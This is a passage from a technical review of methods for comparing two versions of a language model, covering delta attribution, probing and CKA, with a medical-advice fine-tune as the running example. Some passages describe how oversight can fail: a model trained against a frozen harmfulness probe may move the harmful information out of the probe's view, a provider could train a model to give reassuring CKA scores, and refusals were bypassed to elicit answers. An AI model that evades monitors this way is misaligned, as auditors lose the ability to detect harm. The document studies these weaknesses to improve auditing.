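Suppose the reference model wrote a cautious answer and both versions are scored on it. If "mild" gains attribution, it now does more to make that cautious answer likely. This is nearly the opposite of the natural reading, that "mild" now pushes the model towards complacency. That reading holds if the target is the updated model's complacent answer. If each version is scored on its own answer, the subtraction compares two different quantities, and the longer answer will tend to produce larger scores because a log-likelihood adds up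 over tokens.

An investigator can avoid the problem by scoring both answers in both versions. By linearity, subtracting the cautious answer's scores from the complacent answer's gives each token's contribution to the log-likelihood ratio between the two, which is how strongly that token shifts the model towards bad advice over good. This doubles the computation but seems well worth it.

### "Mild" and "headache"

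Ciaperoni and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to score the tokens in their sample prompt about a headache, with a vector of zeros as the baseline for every token. "Headache" scored highest in the fine-tuned model. Its score was higher than in the reference model, but the score for "mild" had increased more. Comparing the models therefore highlights "mild", which plays down the symptom, and this fits the training data.

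"Mild" still ranked first when the fine-tuning was repeated with three random seeds. This check is needed because ordinary variation in training can reorder tokens. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) fine-tuned a model five times on film-review sentiment and compared the importance of neighbouring words in ten test sentences. In 14.5 per cent of the pairs, the order of the two words was unstable from one run to the next. Neighbours often carry overlapping information, as "very" and "good" do in a positive review, so different runs can divide the credit differently. The paper calls the result preliminary, and it measured importance by the attention each word received from the model's layers rather than by Integrated Gradients. The same instability may still affect "mild" and "headache", because they often occur together.

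Three seeds make it unlikely that the result was an accident of one training run. They don't show that it holds for other prompts. A claim that the fine-tuned model relies more on minimising language in general would need scores from many prompts, with words grouped into categories such as urgency cues and words that play symptoms down. The group's sample report also records no placebo comparison for these scores, although it has one for the urgent-care rate. Such a comparison would be cheap. If both fine-tuned models start from the same reference model, its scores cancel out,

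Δφ_updated − Δφ_placebo = φ(M_post, x) − φ(M_placebo, x),

and the investigator only has to subtract the placebo's scores from the updated model's. If "mild" gained as much after training on correct medical advice, its rise would say little about the bad advice.

Ciaperoni and colleagues classify the finding as correlational. A more direct test would be to delete "mild" from a set of urgent prompts and check whether the urgent-care rate recovers more in the updated model than in the reference and placebo models. Their experiment with the clause "but it's probably something serious" used the same design, and the placebo result undermined the obvious explanation.

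### Checking deltas against behaviour

Some feature always tops a list of deltas, even if the update did nothing of interest. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) proposes measures for deciding when to take such a list seriously. Hemmat and Fatemi tested the measures on 45 comparisons, which covered five kinds of classical machine-learning model, three changes of settings for each, and three standard datasets (breast tumours, wines and small images of digits) with 13 to 64 features per example. They scored features by occlusion, with the mean or median of the training examples as the baseline and the class predicted by the updated model as the target.

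Two of their measures connect the deltas to behaviour. Delta conservation error is the average gap between the sum of the deltas and the change in output:

DCE = average over x of |Σᵢ Δφᵢ(x) − Δf(x)|, where Δf(x) = f_post(x) − f_pre(x).

Behaviour–attribution coupling (BAC) is the correlation, across examples, between the total size of the deltas, Σᵢ |Δφᵢ(x)|, and the size of the change in output, |Δf(x)|. High coupling means the scores changed most on the examples where the output changed most.

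| Update | Dataset | Coupling | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine: polynomial to radial kernel | Breast Cancer | 0.998 | 6.6 |
| Random forest: different number of features considered at each split | Digits | 0.997 | 7.5 |
| Random forest: unlimited depth to depth 5 | Breast Cancer | 0.94 | 62.3 |
| Nearest neighbours: 5 neighbours to 10 | Digits | 0.28 | 60.9 |

Substantive updates, which change how a model fits the data, often produced large deltas and high coupling. Updates that Hemmat and Fatemi call cosmetic produced almost none. In five comparisons the conservation error was exactly zero, and the ten most important features were the same in both versions.

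In all five of those comparisons, the two models appear to be the same. Three change only the search algorithm of a nearest-neighbours model, which affects its speed but not which neighbours it finds. Another switches a support vector machine between two formulas for a parameter, which give the same value when every feature has a variance of 1, as standardised features do. The last changes the number of features a random forest on the Wine data considers at each split from √13 to log₂ 13, both of which round down to 3. These zeros confirm that the code works, but they don't show that the measures can recognise an update that really changes a model but does no harm.

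Coupling also does not depend on how large the changes are. On the Wine data, the same switch of formulas in the support vector machine has a coupling of 0.956, and Hemmat and Fatemi list it among their large structural changes. Since the two models should be practically identical, the correlation may be between rounding errors.

Some of the largest shifts may also come from the scoring. A nearest-neighbours model estimates the probability of a class from the share of neighbours that belong to it. Hemmat and Fatemi convert this probability to log-odds, adding a tiny constant to avoid infinite values, so a small change in the share can look like a very large change in the model. If all five neighbours belong to the class, the score is about 20.7. If the model then uses ten neighbours and nine belong to the class, the score drops to about 2.2.

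The conservation error has a more basic ambiguity, because both feature interactions and a change in output at the baseline can raise it. Hemmat and Fatemi treat a high value as a warning that features interact in ways that occlusion can't add up, and recommend Integrated Gradients in that case. But as the derivation above shows, even a complete method leaves a gap between the sum of the deltas and Δf(x), equal to the change in output at the baseline. In their results, the conservation error for logistic regression averages 0.53. The score of a logistic regression is a weighted sum, so its features can't interact and the error must come from the baseline. Subtracting the baseline change before computing the gap would leave a cleaner measure of interactions.

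Hemmat and Fatemi suggest thresholds for routine use. An update is benign if coupling is below 0.2, the deltas are in the smallest quarter, the top ten features overlap by more than 90 per cent and the conservation error is near zero. Coupling above 0.6 with medium or large deltas marks a "behaviour-aligned" shift, which developers may release after a brief human check if accuracy improves. Low coupling with medium or large deltas calls for investigation. They say these values are defaults for small tabular problems, and a language model's developer shouldn't adopt them. High coupling shows only that scores and outputs moved together, which would also happen if an update made a medical model consistently more dangerous.

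Other parts of the approach do carry over to language models. An investigator can run the procedure on two identical copies of a model, where the deltas should be zero, and can check whether deltas are larger on prompts whose answers changed. The figures carry over much less, because a classifier's target is one of a few classes, whereas a language model can give the same advice in countless wordings. Deleting a word may also leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, so the score partly reflects how the model handles unusual text. Hemmat and Fatemi expect that text will need either occlusion of groups of tokens or path methods such as Integrated Gradients, which they leave to future work.

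### Earlier comparisons: rules and explanation shift

Researchers compared explanations over time before anyone applied the idea to language models. In 2018, Demšar and Bosnić tracked feature contributions to detect when the relation between inputs and outcomes had drifted. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) compared two models using rules. It cites a hospital readmission predictor that users had learned to trust for elderly patients. An update raised the system's overall accuracy but introduced errors for those patients.

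One method fits a short set of if-then rules to each model's predictions, then pairs the most similar rules from the two sets. In a dataset of mushrooms, for example, a single rule (poisonous unless the odour is almond, anise or none) correctly classifies 98.5 per cent of the training examples. Unlike a list of changes in each feature's weight, rules can show that an update changed how the model treats a combination of features, such as a certain age together with a certain level of education.

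A slight change in the training data can produce rules that look quite different. The method therefore adds a penalty for dropping an old rule, a step called grounding. The test changed the labels of the examples that one rule covered, retrained the model and checked whether the comparison flagged that rule. It did so in almost all cases when enough labels were changed and the penalty was small. With the largest penalty, old rules survived even when the data no longer supported them, so a penalty meant to make explanations comparable can hide real changes.

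The rules also only approximate the models. Nair and colleagues compared two models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The models had similar accuracies, 80 and 84 per cent, but their rule sets scored only 0.44 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that difference may come from the rules rather than the models, because the weaker model's rules matched its predictions only 81 per cent of the time. The method works on tables with yes-or-no outcomes and has no obvious equivalent for free text.

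Monitoring for explanation shift holds the model fixed and varies the data. In *Explanation shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) compare how a model's predictions are explained on its training data and on new data. They report that this detects changes in the model's behaviour more sensitively than comparing the data directly, and it does not require correct answers for the new cases. Delta attribution instead holds the inputs fixed and varies the model. This matters after a release because users may start asking different questions when the new version arrives. Comparing last month's explanations from the old model with this month's from the new one would then mix changes in the questions with changes in the model. Running both versions on the same stored prompts isolates the effect of the update.

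### Changes that leave the scores alone

Some methods score features other than words in a prompt. *TAME* (2026) scores the tokens of training responses, and Ciaperoni and colleagues score internal concepts in Steerling-8B. When the features are words in a prompt, the way delta attribution is defined prevents it from detecting some changes. For example, if an update adds the same amount to the output for every input, as in f_post = f_pre + 5, every delta attribution is zero although every output has changed.

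The opposite case, in which the internals change but the outputs do not, is harder to notice because behavioural tests miss it too. Integrated Gradients gives identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, however differently they compute it. Sarpong and Commey list this property among the method's axioms as implementation invariance. It is sensible for explaining a prediction but a serious limitation when comparing versions. Suppose fine-tuning replaces a robust way of recognising emergencies with a shortcut that gives the same outputs for the test prompts and for all inputs on or close to the paths to them from the baseline. The gradients along those paths will be the same, so the delta attributions will all be zero. The difference will show only in the hidden states or on prompts where the shortcut fails.

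## Probing: which information became easier or harder to read from the model

Feature attribution can miss a change inside the model that leaves its outputs alone, so the next step is to examine the hidden states directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property of an input from the model's hidden state at one layer. Most are logistic regressions, which multiply each activation in the hidden state x by a learned weight, sum the results and add an offset:

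score = w · x + b.

A positive score means the input probably has the property. Barez and colleagues date the peak of probing to 2016 to 2019, when researchers used probes to test whether a layer held information such as a word's syntactic category or the length of a sentence.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice still recognises emergencies. The test set of 150 medical prompts, 93 of them urgent, could supply the labelled examples. The investigator runs every prompt through both versions and records the hidden state at each layer, usually for the last token or averaged over the last few. With 24 layers and two versions, this gives 48 sets of hidden states. The investigator trains one probe on each set, using the same kind of classifier, training prompts and settings, and compares the probes' accuracy on held-out prompts. Always answering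 "urgent" would be right 62 per cent of the time, so 65 per cent accuracy would mean very little.

If urgency is as easy to read from the model as before, the update probably changed how the model responds to emergencies but not whether it detects them. The model may have stopped detecting them if urgency has become harder to read.

### Fresh probes and transferred probes

Training a fresh probe on each version tests whether the information is still there. Applying the reference model's probe unchanged to the updated model tests whether the information is still stored in the same way. A fresh probe can't test this because it will learn to read the information wherever the update has moved it. Reusing a probe this way only makes sense when the entries of the two versions' hidden states correspond, as they normally do after fine-tuning but not between unrelated models.

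The table compares both probes' accuracy on the updated model with the original probe's accuracy on the reference model.

| Fresh probe | Transferred probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate | As accurate | The information is still there, and the old probe can still read it |
| As accurate | Less accurate | The information is still there, but the model stores it differently |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | The information is harder to read at this layer. The model may have lost it, moved it to another layer or stored it in a form that this kind of probe can't read |
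| Less accurate | As accurate | Something is wrong with the fresh probe, which could have learned the old probe's weights. It may have had too few examples |

The second result can look more dramatic than it is. If an update adds the same vector c to every hidden state, every score changes by the same amount:

w · (x + c) + b = (w · x + b) + w · c.

A shift in a probe's scores can leave the ranking of the prompts the same but move many scores across zero, which changes the probe's answers. AUC does not change under such shifts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a transferred probe has a steady AUC but lower accuracy, it needs only a new threshold.

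### How well probes survive an update

The most direct test is in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them to two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger R1 model. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

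| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled: transferred | Distilled: fresh | Chat: transferred | Chat: fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The transferred probes did about as well on the successors as on the models they came from. Tsatsos takes this to mean that auditors could reuse a probe instead of training a new one for every release. But the fresh probes did better than the transferred ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Harmfulness had become slightly easier to read, and the old probes missed some of the gain. Small losses are also possible. For the distilled Llama model, the interval for the change in AUC runs from −0.034 to 0.012, and Tsatsos warns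 that his intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training data.

He also measured how far each update had turned the "safety direction", which points from the average hidden state for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. The angles ranged from 17 to 35 degrees. If the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a probe left at an angle θ to the new direction would keep cos θ of the separation between them, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. This formula predicts 82 to 86 per cent for the distilled models, but the transferred probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Part of the turn may have been in directions that the probe ignores, since a hidden state can move at right angles to w without changing the score.

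A turn of 30 degrees was also ordinary. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation turned most of them by similar amounts. An investigator who measured only the safety direction might have concluded that distillation had specifically disturbed how the model represents harm.

The probes' threshold carried over to the distilled models less well than their ranking did. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign requests that sound harmful when applied to the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent when applied to the distilled models, although their AUC hardly changed. The scores had probably shifted upwards, as in the formula above. An auditor who reused one of these probes as a filter without adjusting the threshold would block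 many more harmless requests.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found less reliable transfer in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They studied questions that chat models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation, and used prompts that get round the refusals to obtain the models' answers. Their probes predicted these answers from the hidden state after a neutral sentence that only named the occupation, country or person. On the chat models, probes trained on the base models often did as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves, but some did much worse, especially for political figures and invented names. In many of those cases the probe trained on the chat model also did badly, so there may have been little for either probe to read.

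A transferred probe is least trustworthy when developers trained the update against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning that penalises a model when a probe detects harmfulness in its hidden states. Harmful answers became less common only when the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, perhaps because the model could avoid a frozen probe's penalty by storing the same information elsewhere. Someone who then applied the frozen probe to the finished model might wrongly conclude that the harmfulness had gone.

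### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy depends on the classifier and the examples as well as on the model. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, and XSTest has 450 prompts. A linear classifier therefore has many more weights than examples, and can usually fit any labels on its training prompts. Testing on new prompts removes most of this problem, but a probe can still gain accuracy from memorising words that appear in both sets.

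Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The investigator gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task.

In the medical case, the investigator could assign each symptom at random to group A or group B, so that every prompt about headaches belongs to A and every prompt about chest pain to B. Here are some invented results for one layer:

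| | Reference model | Updated model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on urgency | 75% | 88% | +13 points |
| Accuracy on random labels | 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| Selectivity | 15 points | 14 points | −1 point |

Random labels gained as much as urgency did, so the rise from 75 to 88 per cent in the first row is not evidence that the update made urgency easier to read. Both probably rose because the update made individual symptoms easier to tell apart, which helps a probe with any labels that depend on the symptom. Urgency itself may still have become easier to read.

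The random labels have to be consistent. If the investigator flipped a coin for each prompt separately, the probe would score about 50 per cent on new prompts in both versions, and the control would never detect anything. Repeating the control with several random assignments also helps, because one of them might happen to put most of the dangerous symptoms in the same group.

### Probes that are too powerful or too simple

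A classifier with several layers can work out a property that the model never computed, as long as the hidden states still contain the words of the prompt, so researchers prefer linear probes. However, a linear probe can be too simple to detect the property, and a comparison of versions may then miss a change.

This seems to have happened in a study of dense retrieval, a search technique in which a model turns a question and candidate passages into vectors and ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's. In *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025) tested an earlier claim by Reichman and Heck that fine-tuning a model for retrieval adds little to the knowledge it gained in pre-training. They trained new probes at each layer, before and after fine-tuning, to pick the relevant passage from a set of two to five.

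The older language model BERT reached 50 to 60 per cent accuracy, and DPR, a version of BERT fine-tuned for retrieval, did about the same. That range is hard to interpret on its own, since guessing gives 50 per cent with two passages and 20 per cent with five. RepLlama, a retrieval model based on Llama 2, did 18 to 22 per cent better than the original Llama in its deeper layers. Yao and colleagues conclude that the claim holds for DPR but not for every architecture. They add that their accuracies were 10 to 15 per cent lower than in the study they were reproducing, and that they had not checked whether probing suits this task.

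The design has a more serious weakness. The probe receives the question's vector q and the passages' vectors p₁ to p_N side by side, and gives the passage in position i the score

uᵢ = aᵢ · q + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ · pⱼ + bᵢ,

where the a's, c's and b's are learned weights. The question and the passages contribute separately. No term multiplies q by p, so the probe can't measure how well a passage matches the question, which is the very thing that fine-tuning for retrieval improves. It can only learn what relevant passages tend to look like whatever the question. DPR's flat result therefore says little about whether fine-tuning added retrieval knowledge. A probe with a score of the form qᵀMp, where M is a learned matrix, could have tested this.

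### Clues in the wording

A probe may also succeed because the two classes of prompt use different words. The standard check is to train a second classifier on the text alone. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, Tsatsos's best text classifier had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead over the text classifier shrank to 0.11, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20 in the four models. Tsatsos concludes that his probes partly detect the appearance of harm, which would also explain the many false alarms.

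Because both versions receive the same prompts, such clues help both probes and tend to hide a change. If the urgent prompts often contain "sudden" and "severe", a model that no longer represented urgency could still yield an accurate probe, provided its hidden states recorded those two words. An investigator can make the test harder by using pairs of prompts that share most of their words but differ in urgency, such as "my father has crushing chest pain" and "my father had crushing chest pain ten years ago".

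### Information that is present but unused

Even a selective probe on well-matched prompts shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. The activations may encode that a prompt is urgent, for example, without this affecting the model's answer.

Shrivastava and Holtzman tried to test whether the chat models use this information by asking them which of two entities, such as occupations, had more of some attribute. They turned up to 15,000 of these choices per type of entity into a ranking and compared it with the values their probes had predicted. For two attributes of occupations, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7. They take this as a sign that the models actively use the information. But the models' choices could agree with the probes' predictions even if the models were using another copy of the information, in a part of the hidden state the probes don't read.

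Amnesic probing is a stronger test because it removes the information and checks whether behaviour changes. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the investigator replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w,

which leaves nothing along w. One removal is rarely enough, because the same information usually lies along several directions. The investigator therefore trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and continues until new probes do no better than guessing. Removing the same number of random directions provides a control, since any damage to the hidden states may change the answers.

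Running this test on both versions would explain the medical case in a way that accuracy scores can't. Suppose urgency is equally readable in both, but removing it makes the reference model less likely to recommend urgent care and has no effect on the updated model. The update would then have left the information in the model but stopped it from affecting the advice. The investigator should measure the probability of a recommendation, not just the rate, because the updated model's rate is already too low to fall much further. Removing urgency may also remove related information, such as which part of the body hurts, so an effect does not prove that urgency itself was responsible.

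### Finding when a property becomes readable

Developers often save several checkpoints during one round of fine-tuning. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose training the same probe at every layer of every checkpoint and plotting the results as a heatmap of checkpoints against layers. The heatmap would show when and where a property first became readable. If that happened at step 300 and the behaviour changed at step 500, the probe would have given an early warning, but this would not prove that the first change caused the second.

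Their report on the medical fine-tune lists this analysis as an open item because they had not examined any intermediate checkpoints. It remains unknown at which step the bad advice began or whether the internal change was gradual.

The map is more likely to show a change if the investigator probes for a property the update is likely to have introduced, such as whether the answer the model is about to write will play down the symptoms. The investigator would read this from the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. A map for urgency might be flat from the first checkpoint, because the reference model can probably already tell urgent prompts from others.

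Twenty checkpoints of a 24-layer model need 480 probes, one for each layer at each checkpoint, and a few may score well by luck. Requiring a high score in several neighbouring cells of the map, and plotting selectivity instead of accuracy, would make this less likely to mislead. A map made by training a new probe for each cell won't show when the model began to store the property differently. To see that, the investigator needs to apply one fixed probe across checkpoints. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses this design to follow a model's beliefs. The researchers trained probes on the unmodified model with 1,600 true and false statements, checked that they generalised, and then applied them to later checkpoints.

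### A classifier that tells the two versions apart

Ciaperoni and colleagues used a third design for their probe. They collected both versions' responses to 400 medical prompts and fed all the responses to the updated model. They then trained a logistic regression on the hidden states at the third-to-last layer to tell which version had written each response. It classified more than 90 per cent of test examples correctly, and between 94 and 99 per cent in three larger models.

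All the hidden states came from the updated model, so the result doesn't show that the two models' representations were linearly separable, which is how the February version of the paper interpreted it. It shows that the two sets of *responses* differ in ways that the updated model's hidden states reflect. Those differences could include length, tone or favourite phrases as well as safety.

Judging by the urgent-care metric, the classifier relies on much more than the behaviour under investigation. On the 93 urgent scenarios, a rule that attributed every response recommending urgent care to the reference model, and all others to the updated model, would be right for 29.0 per cent of the reference model's responses and 89.2 per cent of the updated model's, an average of 59 per cent. Broader differences in the safety of the advice would explain some of the gap between that and the classifier's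 accuracy, and style could explain the rest. The test examples may also have been easy, because GPT-5.2 wrote the 400 prompts by expanding a smaller set, and many probably resemble one another.

In the published example, steering the updated model away from the classifier's direction made its advice safer, so the direction probably has something to do with safety. To find out how much, an investigator could train the same classifier to separate the reference model's responses from the placebo's. If it was again right more than 90 per cent of the time, fine-tuning on correct advice would be enough to make a model's responses recognisable, and the high accuracy would be little evidence of harm. A more direct check would be to have people grade the updated model's responses as safe or unsafe, then test whether the classifier's scores separate the two groups. Because the same model would have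 written all the responses, differences in style between versions could not help the classifier, and its scores would separate the groups only if they tracked safety or something closely tied to it.

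## Representation similarity: where in the network the two versions diverge

Measures of representation similarity give each layer a score for how alike the two versions' hidden states are. Unlike a probe, which can only test for a property chosen in advance, they let an investigator look for the layers where the versions diverge before knowing what the difference means. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend using them first, to narrow the search before applying slower methods.

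As in probing, the investigator starts with both versions' hidden states for the same prompts at every layer. With n prompts and hidden states of d entries, each layer has two tables of n rows and d columns, X for the reference model and Y for the updated model. The investigator then computes a similarity score for each pair of tables and plots the scores against layer depth. A drop in the score marks a layer where the two versions arrange the prompts differently.

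### Linear CKA

The usual formula is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. After subtracting each column's mean from both tables, the investigator computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

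A more intuitive way to compute the same CKA score is to compare two n by n tables, one for each version. Each table contains the dot product of every pair of prompts' centred hidden states, so its values are high where the version represents two prompts alike. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as a long list of numbers. If the reference model places prompts about chest pain near prompts about strokes, and the updated model places them near prompts about heartburn, the tables differ and the score falls.

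Rotating all the hidden states together doesn't change CKA, because it leaves every dot product the same. Multiplying them all by one positive number doesn't change it either, and centring removes any vector that an update adds to every hidden state. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the first two properties because they were comparing networks trained from different random starting points, which can learn the same features but store them in different neurons. Exchanging neurons is a special case of rotation. The researchers did not want a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change, because such a measure gives all full-rank representations the same score once the hidden states have at least as many entries as there are examples. With 150 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B easily meets that condition, since each of its hidden states has 4,096 entries.

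CKA ignores rotation, which is a weakness when comparing two versions of one model, because later layers read fixed directions. Suppose a later layer reads urgency from the first entry of a hidden state, (3, 1), and the update rotates all hidden states by 90 degrees, which makes this one (−1, 3). CKA is still 1, but the later layer now reads −1 instead of 3, and its output will change unless the update also adjusted that layer to match. A milder version of this may be common. Tsatsos found that distillation turned most of his unrelated control directions about as far as the safety direction. If a whole layer rotates together, CKA doesn't detect it.

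Linear CKA centres the hidden states by subtracting each version's average, so it misses a shift that is the same for every input. Ciaperoni and colleagues steered their updated model towards safer advice by subtracting one fixed vector from the hidden states at a single layer. For the same text, linear CKA between the steered and unsteered hidden states at that layer is exactly 1, although the advice changed. Investigators can detect such shifts by also comparing the two versions' average hidden states and measuring the distance between each prompt's two hidden states without rotating either one.

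### How a few large directions dominate the score

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which the hidden states vary most. To see this, describe each table by its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in order of decreasing variance. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of the components of X and Y, and Mᵢⱼ is the squared correlation between component i of X and component j of Y, then

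CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ Mᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²).

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to an older measure, canonical correlation analysis, but with these variance terms added. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another in both versions, CKA gives it 10,000 times the weight.

Suppose a layer has only two directions, uncorrelated, with variances 100 and 1, and the update erases the second. Then

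CKA = (100 × 100) / (√(100² + 1²) × √(100²)) ≈ 0.99995.

If the second direction carried urgency, the updated model has lost all of it at this layer, but a plot of the CKA scores would not show the loss. Dividing each direction by its standard deviation before computing CKA gives variances of 1 and 1 in the reference model and 1 and 0 in the updated one, which lowers the score to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

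The same two directions show what else can happen:

| Change made by the update | Linear CKA | CKA after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the small direction | 0.99995 | 0.71 |
| Shrinks the small direction to a hundredth of its length | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Replaces the large direction with an unrelated signal of equal variance | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Exchanges the two directions | 1 | 1 |

Standardising therefore reveals the erased direction but hides the shrunken one, because it stretches that direction back to full size. A later layer with fixed weights would still receive only a hundredth of the old signal. Plain CKA carries the opposite risk. As the replaced direction shows, its score can fall almost to zero when only one large direction changes, even though the small direction is intact.

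Ciaperoni and colleagues call the standardised version whitened CKA, although whitening usually also involves removing the correlations between dimensions. Full whitening would be useless here because, with 150 prompts and thousands of dimensions, it would normally give every layer a score of exactly 1. Standardising each dimension separately avoids this but makes the result depend on the choice of axes, so whitened CKA changes under most rotations.

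Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested a realistic version of the erased-direction example in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until each similarity measure showed a bigger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a probe could classify a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components, where guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

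| Measure | Components deleted before it registered a change | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

The last of these measures looks best, but it responds strongly to differences that probably don't matter. It rated the seventh layers of two models trained from different random seeds as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Ding and colleagues found it the most consistent measure across their tests, perhaps partly because it weights directions by standard deviation instead of variance. In the two-direction example, its equivalent of the CKA score falls to about 0.995, a drop a hundred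 times larger than CKA's.

The 97 per cent figure probably overstates the problem for comparing versions. Models trained from different seeds differ a lot, so a change had to be large to count as detected. Two fine-tuning runs from the same reference model differ much less, so CKA could detect smaller changes against that baseline.

### Outliers and manipulated scores

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* what happens when part of the data moves. Take two identical copies of a table, choose a group of examples in one copy, and move the group further and further in any single direction. Linear CKA between the copies tends to

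ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖m‖²/v) × √D,

where ρ is the group's share of the examples, m its mean hidden state before the move, v the average squared length of all the hidden states, and D the effective number of dimensions they occupy. For one prompt out of 150, with a hidden state of average length and D = 25, the limit is 5/149, or about 0.03. The other 149 prompts are exactly where they were.

They also tested this on an image classifier, using the hidden states just before the output for 10,000 images. Moving some of these hidden states in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes lowered CKA to 0, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90 per cent of the images correctly from both the original and altered hidden states. Moving a single image's hidden state also lowered the score drastically, but only when they moved it very far.

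Scores can be misleadingly high as well. CKA was high between the early layers of a network trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels and one not trained at all, although their filters were drastically different. This may be partly because similar inputs stay similar after a few layers of almost any network. For example, two prompts about chest pain share words, so both versions of a medical model will represent them similarly in the early layers. High scores there are therefore weak evidence that an update did not change those layers.

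Davari and colleagues then retrained the classifier to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the grid of scores between every pair of its layers. They made the map resemble a Christmas tree and a sword, among other things, while accuracy fell only from 85.9 per cent to between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. They say they don't mean to discredit CKA and that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications, but they urge caution when it isn't known how a model was produced, as is often the case for an auditor. A provider who knew that an auditor would check CKA could presumably train a model to produce reassuring scores.

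### Similarity by chance

With few examples, even unrelated representations get high scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that chance similarity grows with the ratio of d to n. If the hidden states vary equally in every direction, a short calculation puts the expected CKA between two unrelated tables at about

d / (n + d).

With 4,096 entries, this is 0.96 for 150 prompts and 0.29 for 10,000. The inflation is normally smaller for real hidden states because their variance is concentrated in far fewer directions. But standardising spreads the variance out, which probably makes whitened CKA more prone to inflation than plain CKA.

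Most of the inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. Every hidden state has a large dot product with itself, whichever model produced it, so the diagonals match even when the other entries don't. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets the diagonals to zero, and Gröger and colleagues cite two newer corrections. A larger sample also helps. When *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models, linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images. Two versions of one model may need fewer examples, but 150 prompts is still a small sample.

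Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works with any measure. They repeatedly shuffle the rows of one table, pairing each prompt's hidden state with another prompt's, and recompute the score. Real scores below the top few per cent of the shuffled scores become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match is still 1. After this correction, much of the reported convergence between large models trained on different kinds of data disappeared. The models still agreed about which examples are each other's nearest neighbours, a measure with a much lower chance level. For example, when each prompt's 10 nearest neighbours are drawn from 150 prompts, unrelated models will share about 7 per cent of them. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) keeps kernel alignment but changes its input, first approximating the curved surface near which the data lie.

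For an update, the similarity between the reference model and a placebo is a more useful baseline than shuffling, because it shows how far ordinary fine-tuning moves each layer. Shuffling tests only whether two representations are related at all, and a fine-tuned model is already known to be related to its reference model.

Gröger and colleagues also warn that if researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper models will get higher scores because there are more pairs to choose from. Looking for the *lowest* score in a profile has the same problem, since some layer always scores lowest, whether or not the update did anything special there. To correct for this selection, researchers should compare the lowest score in the updated model's profile with the lowest score in the placebo's, even if the two occur at different layers.

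### Early layers stay put, late layers move

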